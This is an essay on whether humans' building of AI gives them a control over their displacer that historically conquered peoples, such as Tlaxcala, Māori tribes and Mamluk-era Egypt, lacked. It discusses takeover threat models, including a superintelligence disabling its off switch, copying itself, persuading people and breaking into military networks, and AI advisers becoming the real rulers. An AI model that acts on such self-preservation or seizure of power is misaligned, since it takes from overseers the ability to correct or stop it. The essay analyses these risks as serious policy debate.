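# Does building AI ourselves give humanity a control that conquered peoples lacked?

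## The comparison with conquest and the objection that humans build AI themselves

People who fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive power over the future, often compare humanity with societies that a stronger newcomer conquered or pushed aside. One objection is that AI exists only if people build it, whereas the Aztecs had no say in whether Spanish ships crossed the Atlantic. Somebody has to make the chips, pay for the data centres and decide to train the model, and each of those people could refuse. So a society that sees the danger can stop or build something safer, a protection that no conquered people had.

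Some writers who worry about AI acknowledge that humans build it and have some say over it. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) compares the coming of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in practically all cognitive tasks) with the arrival of a superior alien civilisation, but notes that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say". In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the alien comparison as a useful intuition but "very far" from a proof, and likewise concedes, in a parenthesis, that "we get to build the aliens in question". Judging how much control this gives us is harder than either remark suggests.

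### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

A conquest analogy is an inference about AI takeover from how one human society conquered or displaced another. The displacer is the party that takes over the other's position, resources or power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) built such an analogy from three early sixteenth-century campaigns.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million. On the way inland he gathered allies who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. In 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses. By the time Cortés returned for the final assault in May 1521, smallpox had killed many on all sides. He won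 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He promised the emperor peace, then ambushed his retinue, captured him and used him to give orders to the empire. Pizarro later ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

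Afonso de Albuquerque's case is unusual and in some ways the most telling. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a Portuguese plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against empires far richer than Portugal. In several battles his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder, and neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he never tried to conquer whole empires, so his success was also the smallest of the three.

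From these cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows little about the place it invades, and quarrels within its own ranks. Kokotajlo uses this to argue against the belief that an AI would need godlike technology to take over, and thinks that better software for piloting drones, breaking into networks, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough. Since the conquistadors won largely by diplomacy, the fight could also be between human factions rather than between humans and robots. One faction with AI advisers might beat the others, and the advisers might turn out at the end to be the real rulers.

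The comparison depends on why the conquistadors won. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving, and doubts that they would have taken Mexico. So technology cannot be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo guesses, as a non-expert, that the Spaniards and Portuguese had practice at conquest and their victims had no practice at responding to it. This part of the comparison is harder to apply to AI, because no AI would have practice at taking over a world, and Kokotajlo has to suppose that superior intelligence would substitute for experience. Readers also objected that disease mattered more than the essay allowed. Kokotajlo first limited the lesson to times of chaos and disruption, then read three histories of the subject and withdrew the limit. Kokotajlo grants in the essay that a single set of cases proves nothing about AI.

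Even if Kokotajlo is right about all of it, the lesson is about what a small force can do once it has landed. Kokotajlo asks how so few could beat so many, but does not ask whether the many could have kept the few from coming, since the conclusion does not depend on it. Native rulers had choices after the landing, above all which side to take, but nothing in the essay suggests that they had any control over whether the expeditions sailed.

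Some Spaniards did have some control over Cortés's expedition. It was illegal, and his superiors sent an army twice the size of his to arrest him, but he defeated it and took the survivors into his own ranks. This both supports and weakens the objection. With AI, the same society sends the expedition and receives it, which is the difference the objectors have in mind. But Cortés's superiors were on the sending side too, and he was already holding an emperor captive by the time they used force to stop him.

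### The objection in steps

Written out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. Advanced AI comes about only through human acts.
2. So humanity controls whether and how it comes about.
3. A society that controls the arrival of its displacer, and recognises the danger, will act.
4. So recognition protects us as it did not protect the conquered.

Recognition here is the point at which a society, or those who decide for it, believes that it may be displaced. Control in step 2 means control over development, which is the power to decide whether, when and how anyone builds advanced AI. This differs from control over a finished AI system, which is what many people have in mind when they say "we are in control."

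Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a similar argument, in which a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people failed at several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. The shortest version the paper quotes is the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". The paper finds little promise in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence could earn money, persuade people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. Russell argues that nearly any goal gives a machine a motive to disable its off switch, since even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is off. If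 this is right, the objection has to rest on people's control over whether to build a superintelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1 as a description of the present. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the people most alarmed about AI, accept it. They argue that if someone builds superhuman AI, loss of control is the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). But step 1 may become less accurate under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems and humans do less and less of it.

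The move from step 1 to step 2 depends on whether "humanity" means people individually or as a group. Every driver in a traffic jam could have stayed at home, but the drivers had no way to decide together to keep the road clear. Similarly, each act that goes into building AI may be in some person's power (distributive control) even if people lack the ability to make a decision as a group and carry it out (collective control). Step 3 requires collective control, but step 1 supports only the claim that people have distributive control.

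Other critics accept that somebody is in a position to decide but deny that the decision would last. They dispute the inference from step 2 to step 3 on three grounds.

Competition is the most familiar obstacle to human control over how AI is built. Companies and states building the most capable models may face a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. How serious the problem is depends on what the rivals want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a trust game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defects only for fear that the other will, so reassurance could be enough to prevent defection.

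As the technology spreads, stopping today's builders achieves little if many others can take their place. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall the copies. The economy also comes to depend more on AI the longer people wait, so stopping later would do more economic damage.

Russell, who takes the danger seriously, gave an early version of this scepticism. He valued human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars and expected the momentum behind it to overwhelm a philosopher's vague objections. He also thought a ban would be hard to draft, because progress happens on whiteboards around the world, nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid, and work on harmless tools such as game-playing programs and travel planners often yields general techniques. He concluded that if ending progress is the only solution,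 the problem will not be solved. The whiteboard picture describes frontier AI less well now than it did in 2019, because training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning computing power and the physical chips that supply it.

Step 3 has its own weakness, since people disagree about whether there is a danger. Pinker, in an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, compares the fear of annihilation by AI with the panic over computers failing on 1 January 2000. He argues that intelligence and the urge to dominate occur together in *Homo sapiens*, but that a designed intelligence need not have that urge. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues question the idea that more intelligent species naturally drive out less intelligent ones. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists a similar doubt, that elephants are much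 more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them.

The protection that step 4 promises is needed only if these critics are wrong. In that case they are still respected and persuasive, and a society that listens to them will not recognise the danger in time to use whatever control it has. Swoboda and colleagues expect the disagreement to last even when a particular dangerous model is close, because new abilities appear in ways that are hard to predict and developers understand little of how their systems work. Yet a moratorium, an agreed or imposed stop to building AI beyond a stated level, would require many governments and firms to accept at roughly the same time that the level is near. The four steps give no reason to expect recognition that early, so the objectors have to add it as a further assumption.

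### The gorilla problem

In one well-known comparison, unlike in conquest, the displacer comes from the displaced group's own ancestors. Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. "The gorilla problem" is his name for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines.

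The important word in that passage for the objection is "accidentally", which Russell puts in brackets. No ape chose the outcome or could have chosen it. Millions of years of ordinary matings and births produced a different species, which ended up holding the power. That species came from the apes' own lineage, but this gave the apes no control over what happened. So the fact that a displacer comes from us does not by itself show that we can stop it.

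The comparison with conquest has a limit. If people end up with machines cleverer than themselves, that will have happened "by design", as Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* puts it. AI companies have budgets and plans, and they have heard the warnings. This real difference restores a good part of the objection that humans build AI themselves, but how much depends on what exactly is intended. Each company intends its next model, but it doesn't follow that anybody intends the combined result of all those models, or has ever been in a position to approve or reject it.

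Russell also retells a story in which a society does approve or reject the whole. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), one party becomes convinced that machines will outgrow their makers and thinks it has a duty to stop this while it still can. It wins a terrible civil war, and the country destroys its machines. People in the novel recognize the danger and act on it, as step 3 requires, but they have to fight a war first, and only one country has to be persuaded.

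### Whether, when, how and by whom

Step 2 is about control over "whether and how" AI comes about, but "control" ordinarily covers more than that. It involves four powers, and a person or institution can have one without the others.

The power to decide whether advanced AI comes to exist is the greatest, because it requires control over everyone able to build it. The advice "Don't build one" is addressed to all of them. The power to decide when advanced AI arrives is more modest. It includes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping development, and its value depends on how people use the extra time.

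Humans have power over how AI comes about, while conquered peoples had no such power over their invaders. The Aztecs, for example, had no part in Cortés's upbringing. This is the biggest difference between AI and an invader. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, appealed to this power when he complained that everybody is going for more intelligence and said that since "we're making these beings" we should take care to make them care about us (Fortune, 2026). But using this power that way requires knowledge as well as authority. A company may have the final say over every detail of a model's training and still not know which details would produce a system that cares about anyone. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who starved because he got exactly what he asked for.

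The last power is control over who builds AI. According to Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a handful of very large private companies are racing each other to develop artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. A government that shut down its own companies would change who is in the race, but any further effect would depend on the companies it could not shut down.

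Engineers' power to shape AI systems does not show that people could decline to have such systems at all. A firm with almost complete control over its own model has no control over its rivals' models. The protection in step 4 requires either power over whether AI is built or enough power over how it is built to make the finished system safe. Power over when it is built could help people gain one of these, but a delay does not reduce the danger unless someone uses it. Changing who builds it protects people only if the new builder is able and willing to do something different.

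## What choices conquered peoples had

The objection is that we build AI ourselves, whereas conquered peoples had no say in the arrival of those who displaced them. That was true of some peoples. In 1835 two Māori groups invaded the Chatham Islands, far to the east of New Zealand, and conquered the Moriori who lived there, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. The Moriori had no part in the decision to invade, or in the European trade that had given the invaders access to guns.

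Many other peoples had more say than this. Their rulers could refuse an alliance, close a harbour or decline to buy a weapon, and some understood that these decisions were dangerous. The comparison depends on who held these powers and whether anyone could use them on behalf of a whole society.

### Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés

Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces east of the Aztec capital that had held out against the empire for decades. In early September 1519 Cortés marched into its territory, and its army fought him. In *Xicotencatl*, a reassessment of the Tlaxcaltec general of that name, Hassig argues that the Tlaxcaltecs were winning. More than 45 Spaniards died. Cortés had about 250 men left, not all of them fit, about ten wounded horses, and dwindling food and arms. Hassig thinks Cortés would have lost if the fighting had continued.

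The four rulers then made peace and offered an alliance. This was a reasonable choice, because Tlaxcala was losing many soldiers in the war and the Spaniards would be useful allies. Armies in the region tried to break the enemy's formation and rush through the gap, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen were good at breaking formations, so even a few Spaniards would be valuable beside a large Tlaxcaltec army. Tlaxcala badly needed this advantage because enemy states surrounded it and its long-term position against the Aztecs was hopeless.

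Rivalry within Tlaxcala also favored peace with the Spaniards. The general, Xicotencatl the Younger, was heir to one of the two leading provinces and already held most of the power there. Maxixcatl, the king of the other, stood to lose influence if Xicotencatl defeated the Spaniards. The rulers ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop fighting, but he gave in only when the troops of Maxixcatl's province and of an allied city withdrew. Hassig reads the dispute as a contest between the two provinces that the Spaniards triggered more than caused. His reading is partly an inference about motives, since the only first-hand accounts are Spanish and most date from years later.

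The rulers knew that the Spaniards were dangerous, but they misjudged what kind of rule would follow. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a dominant city in central Mexico taxed its subjects and otherwise left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs had a chance to reconsider in 1520, when Cortés fled back to them from Tenochtitlán after losing more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcaltecs. Xicotencatl argued against continuing the alliance, but the rulers renewed it and demanded more in return, including lordship over three neighbouring cities. The next year Cortés hanged Xicotencatl, for desertion according to the usual account and for political reasons according to Hassig.

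Tlaxcala fared better from this than one might expect. It supplied tens of thousands of warriors and afterwards negotiated some autonomy under Spanish rule. In *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025), Stephanie Wood finds little evidence in Nahuatl-language sources that the Nahuas, who included both Aztecs and Tlaxcaltecs, thought of themselves as a conquered people. For the region as a whole the result was three centuries of colonial rule, but nobody was making decisions for the whole region. Hassig writes that there were "no Indian versus Spanish interests" at the time, only those of Tlaxcala, the Aztecs and other states. Such divisions favour the conquest by diplomacy that Kokotajlo describes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

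Even a united Mexico would have had power over Cortés but not over Spain. If Tlaxcala had destroyed his force in September 1519, other expeditions would probably have followed from Cuba, where Spaniards had lived for years, and one of them would probably have brought smallpox.

### Buying guns because the neighbours had them

In New Zealand during the 1810s, Hongi Hika and other leaders of the northern tribe Ngāpuhi urged missionaries to settle on their part of the coast. Hongi, who did not convert, wanted the trade that a mission would attract, including muskets, according to RNZ's *The Musket Wars*.

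The first muskets were few and poor, and they frightened more people than they killed. Around 1807–8 a rival tribe, Ngāti Whātua, used traditional weapons to ambush and defeat Ngāpuhi musketeers. The balance changed as Ngāpuhi bought more muskets. In 1821 Hongi came back from Sydney with hundreds of them, and by the end of 1823 he had defeated tribes from Auckland to Rotorua. Soon all the tribes were trading for guns, according to the history site NZHistory. In 1820 a single musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, so a tribe that wanted to arm itself had to reorganise its economy around paying for weapons. The wars, most of which took place between 1818 and 1840, led directly or indirectly to around 20,000 deaths by Keane's estimate, in a population of perhaps 100,000.

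Any tribe could refuse to buy muskets, but a tribe that refused while its enemies bought them risked attack. Māori had ways to avoid fighting, and Watters, in *Musket wars*, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and escape among them. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi fought each other with traditional weapons, although muskets were available, because they were close kin and wanted to limit the deaths. So two sides could both choose not to use a weapon, at least when they were closely related. The arms race ended without a general agreement. Once a tribe had as many guns as it needed, it could return to normal production, and raiders lost the advantage they had held over people without guns.

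Historians disagree about how far muskets caused the Musket Wars. Angela Ballara, in *Taua* (2003), treats the fighting largely as a continuation of customary Māori warfare. Others stress the potato, which women and slaves could grow, leaving men more time to fight, and which fed war parties on long journeys. The pressure to buy guns may have been real even if the quarrels were old, since a tribe had more reason to fear muskets in the hands of an old enemy. But the Musket Wars did not end Māori control of New Zealand. Britain annexed the country in 1840, and by the end of the 1850s settlers outnumbered Māori. The muskets matter to the comparison with AI because they gave each tribe a reason to want Europeans nearby.

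West African rulers had even clearer control over the Europeans' arrival. According to Social Science Space, the first Atlantic traders needed licences from local rulers to build settlements, and their weapons gave them no decisive advantage over African armies. The gun-slave cycle is one theory of how the rulers lost much of their freedom to refuse the slave trade. In this theory, states that sold captives received muskets. A state that stayed out of the trade had no muskets and became a target for raids, and captives were the only thing in great demand that it could sell to buy them. Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described this in 1974 as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state had to raid its neighbours or be raided by them.

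Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the theory on annual British figures from 1699 to 1807. The customs records have no separate series for guns, so Whatley used gunpowder instead. The other two series are the number of captives that British ships bought and the value of the goods that paid for them. All three grew over the century, which by itself shows little, because any expansion of trade would raise them together. Whatley therefore estimated the long-run relationship among them and asked what happened after a year in which gunpowder imports were above the level that this relationship implies. In simplified form, the equation for captives is:

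Δ ln S(t) = α · e(t−1) + effects of earlier changes + error

Here S is the number of captives, e is the gunpowder surplus in logarithms, and α is the response of S to e one year later. If guns helped people capture others, α should be positive.

The estimate is positive but uncertain. For British gunpowder as a whole, α is 0.12 with a p-value of 0.204, so chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in five. Some British gunpowder was used to capture people whom French or Portuguese ships bought. To allow for this, Whatley weighted gunpowder by the British share of trade in the 18 ports that British traders used most, which raised α to 0.15 and lowered the p-value to 0.053. The evidence is stronger for the other half of the cycle. When exports of captives rose, gunpowder shipments kept growing for another two or three years.

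Whatley also repeated the analysis with 17 other goods in place of gunpowder and considers that the result survives. But glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one class of textiles also gave significant results, so part of the effect may come from imports in general. Another test uses the fact that spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry made powder cheap after wars, for reasons unrelated to Africa. Its estimates are similar, at 0.18 to 0.19, but peace also revived the slave trade in other ways, which makes the test less reliable. Whatley also reports that one per cent more gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years. This is almost certainly a slip for 0.5 per cent, because the model is in logarithms and the paper's own five-year estimates from a simpler regression are 0.36 and 0.40.

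Several historians had rejected the cycle as too simple. Philip Curtin argued that African states often fought for political reasons and sold captives as a by-product. John Thornton thought they more likely wanted guns because they were creating larger armies, for complicated reasons internal to their societies. Radburn (2021), in *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*, mentions another doubt, that some of the guns were so bad they exploded in the user's hands. Whatley answers the political explanation by arguing that the slave trade itself influenced what states fought about. National totals cannot settle this because they do not record why any particular state went to war.

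The kingdom of Asante, in what is now Ghana, restricted the spread of guns to stay stronger than its neighbours. It won independence from its neighbour Denkyira in 1701, after getting firearms and blocking Denkyira's access to them. Later it controlled its northern territories by forbidding the movement of arms northward. European states conquered most of West Africa only in the late nineteenth century, long after Britain had abolished its slave trade, so the cycle does not explain the conquest. But if the theory is right, rulers were unable to end the trade even though each could turn a trader away.

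### Japan's closure to most Europeans

Portuguese traders reached Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Local warlords behaved much as Māori chiefs later would, copying the newcomers' guns and competing for visits from their ships. One lord on the island of Kyushu converted to Christianity and in 1580 ceded the port of Nagasaki to the Jesuits.

Half a century later Japan had one effective government. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a coalition of rival lords in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His successors worried about Christian converts, whose loyalty might lie abroad, and about lords in western Japan who could use foreign trade to enrich and arm themselves. They also knew that Spain had taken the Philippines. Between 1633 and 1639 the shogunate banned Japanese from travelling overseas, crushed a largely Christian rebellion and expelled the Portuguese. When the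 Portuguese in Macau sent a mission in 1640 to ask to resume trade, the shogunate executed 61 of its members.

The shogunate could do all this because no lord was strong enough to keep a harbour open against its wishes, and because the sea limited the ways into the country. It also gave up little, since Japan grew its own food and Chinese and Dutch merchants still brought silk and other goods to Nagasaki, where the Dutch were confined to a small artificial island from 1641. No European state of the time could easily have sent a force large enough to change the shogun's mind, and Portugal did not avenge its envoys.

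The policy lasted more than two hundred years, during which Europeans and Americans developed steamships and much better artillery. In 1852 the Dutch warned the shogunate that an American expedition was coming, but recognising the danger was no longer enough to keep the Americans out. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, returned with a larger squadron in 1854, and obtained a treaty that opened two ports. The old rivalry revived in the 1860s, when the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū bought Western weapons and led the overthrow of the shogunate, which was gone by 1868.

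Japan was never a colony, and it soon acquired colonies of its own. It belongs here because it faced outsiders who might have displaced it and acted in time, though it is hard to say how much the closure contributed to its escape. The change within Japan is more informative. Its geography was the same in 1580 and 1640, and the strength of the Portuguese had barely changed, but the lords who had competed for Portuguese ships now had a government above them that could decide for everyone.

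### Egypt's slave soldiers

The Mamluks displaced a ruling house that had brought them in and trained them itself. They were enslaved boys and young men, at this period mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, whom Muslim rulers bought, converted and trained as cavalry. The Ayyubids, the family of Saladin, had ruled Egypt since the 1170s and had long used such soldiers. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan from 1240, bought unusually large numbers of them and quartered an elite regiment of perhaps a thousand on an island in the Nile. He had reason to prefer them, because his relatives were fighting one another for the family's lands and his mamluks had stayed with him in 1239 when most of his other troops deserted.

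Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was in Egypt. The mamluks helped destroy that army the following spring. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived to take the throne and begun to promote his own followers over his father's regiment. In May 1250 a group of mamluks killed him, and their commanders took power. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

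Of the five cases, this one comes closest to building AI. Sultan al-Salih decided whether to buy the soldiers who would displace his dynasty, how many to buy, and how to raise them. The danger was already known, since Turkish slave soldiers in Iraq had murdered a caliph in 861. Their upbringing made al-Salih's soldiers loyal to him, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir. He could have chosen not to buy them, but he would then have faced armed relatives and a crusade with troops he had good reason to distrust.

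The losers were a dynasty and its supporters, not Egyptian society as a whole. For most Egyptians, one military elite of foreign origin replaced another, and they had no say in the purchase or the coup.

### What no choice of theirs could reach

Conquered peoples thus had more in common with us than the objection implies. Tlaxcala's rulers, the Māori tribes and, if the gun-slave theory is right, many West African states could choose how to deal with the newcomers, but rivalry made the dangerous option sensible for each of them. They still made their own decisions, but rivalry left them no choice in practice. People who think competition will force companies and states to build AI make the same kind of argument.

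The choices most of these peoples had still differed greatly from those humanity has over AI. Nobody in Mexico, New Zealand, West Africa or Japan could have prevented Europe from existing or Europeans from building ships. At most, they could control who came ashore, on what terms and with whose help. Egypt is the exception among the five cases, since al-Salih's regiment existed only because he paid for it. Japan controlled access about as fully as any state has, but the ships that came in 1853 were far more dangerous than those it had turned away. If everyone able to build advanced AI stopped, nobody would be left to keep improving it as Europeans had improved their ships. But a country that stopped alone would be in Japan's position, able to keep the technology out of its own territory for a while but unable to affect what others were making.

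These five cases refute the claim that conquered peoples never had a say, since one good counterexample is enough. They cannot show how often rivalry takes a people's choices away, because each was included for involving a choice worth discussing. Nor can they show that a single government is enough to keep intruders out. Qing China also had one, and it confined European trade to the port of Canton from 1757, but Britain forced it to open more ports in 1842. Saying that Mexico or West Africa failed to act together also involves some hindsight, because the people living there had little reason to think of themselves as one side until outsiders treated them as one. A general claim would need a list of first contacts compiled without regard to how they ended, including those where people kept the strangers out and so are not studied as conquered.

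## The case that control over AI development is real

People who think our control over AI is real argue mainly that advanced AI will not exist unless people build it, whereas the Spaniards would have come to Mexico in 1519 even if everyone there had stayed at home. To keep out an invader, a society has to win a war, and perhaps another when the next expedition lands. People can prevent advanced AI just by not doing some difficult and expensive things, such as buying chips by the hundred thousand, powering data centres and paying researchers enough to keep them from rival firms. They would meet no resistance from the AI itself, because it would not exist yet.

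In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, describes choosing not to build dangerous AI as "averting doom by not building the doom machine". She compares it to not eating sand. "The whole world coordinates to barely eat any sand at all", without a treaty or inspectors, because hardly anybody wants to. If advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including its builders, a sensible person would not build it even with no rivals or laws to consider, and spreading accurate information might be most of what is needed to prevent it. Sharpe (2025) came to a similar view after a twelve-week course on AI safety, writing in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law".

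But omission is enough only if every group able to build advanced AI declines. Stopping a group that goes ahead takes inspections, controls on chip sales or, as a last resort, force. So the omission argument works only for people who would rather not build a dangerous AI. Grace's answer, in effect, is that few people would want to build one if they understood the danger.

Governments could also restrain unwilling AI developers within their own borders. Carl Shulman, a researcher who opposes a pause by the United States alone, grants this in the discussion under Sharpe's essay. He writes that the American and Chinese governments "have the power to prohibit their own AI companies" from racing to create AI that overthrows them, if they believed the risk was serious and wanted to prioritize stopping it.

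### Grace's answers to the reasons against trying

In December 2022, many people who worried about AI tried not to speed it up, but few of those Grace knew considered slowing it down. She collected the reasons they gave.

Many of them thought of technology as a path that the world must follow. Grace replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies", even valuable ones. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Her other examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She also thinks economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing about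 300,000 Americans a year.

A more specific worry was that slowing down means losing an arms race. Grace answers with three simple games between two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units, unless the technology destroys everything, in which case both lose ten. These are one player's expected payoffs:

| | No risk of destruction | 50 per cent risk | Certain destruction |
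|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If building AI carries no risk of destruction, each player does better by building whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If destruction is certain, building is always worse. At a 50 per cent risk, each player does best by copying the other, as in a trust game, and two players who can talk to each other have a good chance of stopping.

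With the same payoffs, which game we are in depends on p, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 45 per cent. If the rival builds anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10, so joining is better until p reaches 90 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. With her payoffs, those researchers are in an arms race. But Grace made the payoffs up, and she points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If destruction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent, in the middle of the researchers' range. This supports her conclusion that it is far from obvious we are in an arms race, but it doesn't justify being sure that we are not.

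In Grace's more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples, unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and safety research is half as useful to the rival as to the side that does it. The best policy is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a half-safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of one's own. Grace does not think this model is very good either, but it shows that racing can be a mistake even when the people in the race think they have no choice.

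Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the discussion of Sharpe's essay, goes further and denies that AI companies face a coordination problem. He argues that their founders and staff would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and that the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would spread widely. Each company therefore weighs roughly the same gains and losses as society does, and companies disagree because they hold different beliefs about the risk. If this is right, people still have control and are choosing to build AI. But in Grace's table, destruction hurts both players equally, and at low risk they still face a prisoner's dilemma because the winner takes something from the loser. So Barnett's argument also requires that winning bring no large private prize, and investors in AI companies seem to expect one.

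People also told Grace that the whole world could never agree. She thinks they picture a treaty that everyone has an incentive to break, but that much coordination comes from stigma, imitation or separate countries passing similar laws for similar reasons. For example, no worldwide treaty bans countries from genetically altering their citizens, yet hardly any have tried to do it.

Grace responds to people who thought persuasion hopeless by citing the survey and her own conversations with taxi drivers and other strangers, some of whom were already worried. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would slow AI development considerably, but admits she has little evidence for this. At least one reader reported the opposite experience, saying that friends and family found the idea crazy.

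Some of the remaining reasons concern what a slowdown would achieve. Grace replies that even a delay of only a year or two would give eight billion people another year in which some could do something useful, and that public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020. She argues that regulators who do not understand AI can still slow it down, since clumsy rules hold up all kinds of activity unintentionally. She also does not accept that asking for caution betrays AI researchers, who presumably do not want to destroy the world. She is less sure about the claim that fast progress now is safer, and thinks the arguments for it could go either way.

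Grace sees a "can't do attitude" behind all these reasons. The people who dismissed a slowdown had spent about fifteen years on a far more ambitious plan, to design a perfectly good superintelligence. They worked harder whenever they hit a technical obstacle but gave up at the first political one. She writes that if they had been as easily discouraged about technical safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005.

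The charge is fair, but a few dozen people can solve a technical problem for everyone, while a slowdown requires others to hold back too. Grace tentatively guesses that some attempt at a slowdown is worthwhile, though she doesn't claim to have shown that it would work. She mainly wants people to think about it before ruling it out.

### Whether a pause would store up progress

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections to slowing down. The first is that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, creating what people in the field call an overhang. Developers could then advance quickly when the pause ended, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The second is that public pressure could lead to restrictions on the wrong companies, limiting those that employ safety teams and openly say they are building general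 AI, while missing those that build much the same thing and call it a tool.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents of the first problem in several hundred graphs of technological progress. He searched for cases where an outside force paused steady growth and progress then quickly returned to its old trend. The nearest match was the land speed record. It hardly changed between 1939 and 1963, at first because the war diverted industry. It then rose rapidly for two years once car builders could get jet engines, but did not quite reach the old trend.

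Heninger suggests that good examples are so rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students lose interest in a field that may be banned again, and suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. One unconvinced reader replied to AI Impacts that the bottleneck for AI may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits this worry, since the engines improved for reasons unrelated to cars. But AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too.

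In the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader suggested the 1922 naval treaty as an example, since it restricted battleships for over a decade before an enormous wartime build-up. Heninger found the tonnage figures too unreliable to use. He also thought that the size of a navy mostly reflects the international situation, and that the United States would have built many ships in the 1940s with or without a treaty.

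Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, argues that a limit on training leads to faster progress only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. He doubts that they could catch up fully, because a very large training run goes better after practice on a slightly smaller one. A commenter replied that a shortage of computing power might push researchers towards much more efficient methods, which would work even better once they had more computing power. Nobody has good evidence on this. The possibility of faster progress after a limit is a reason to avoid a short pause that ends abruptly, but it does not settle whether people are able to stop.

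### Technologies that people held back from

History offers some evidence that people can stop developing a technology. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys cases of delay and restraint. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but warns that many need further investigation.

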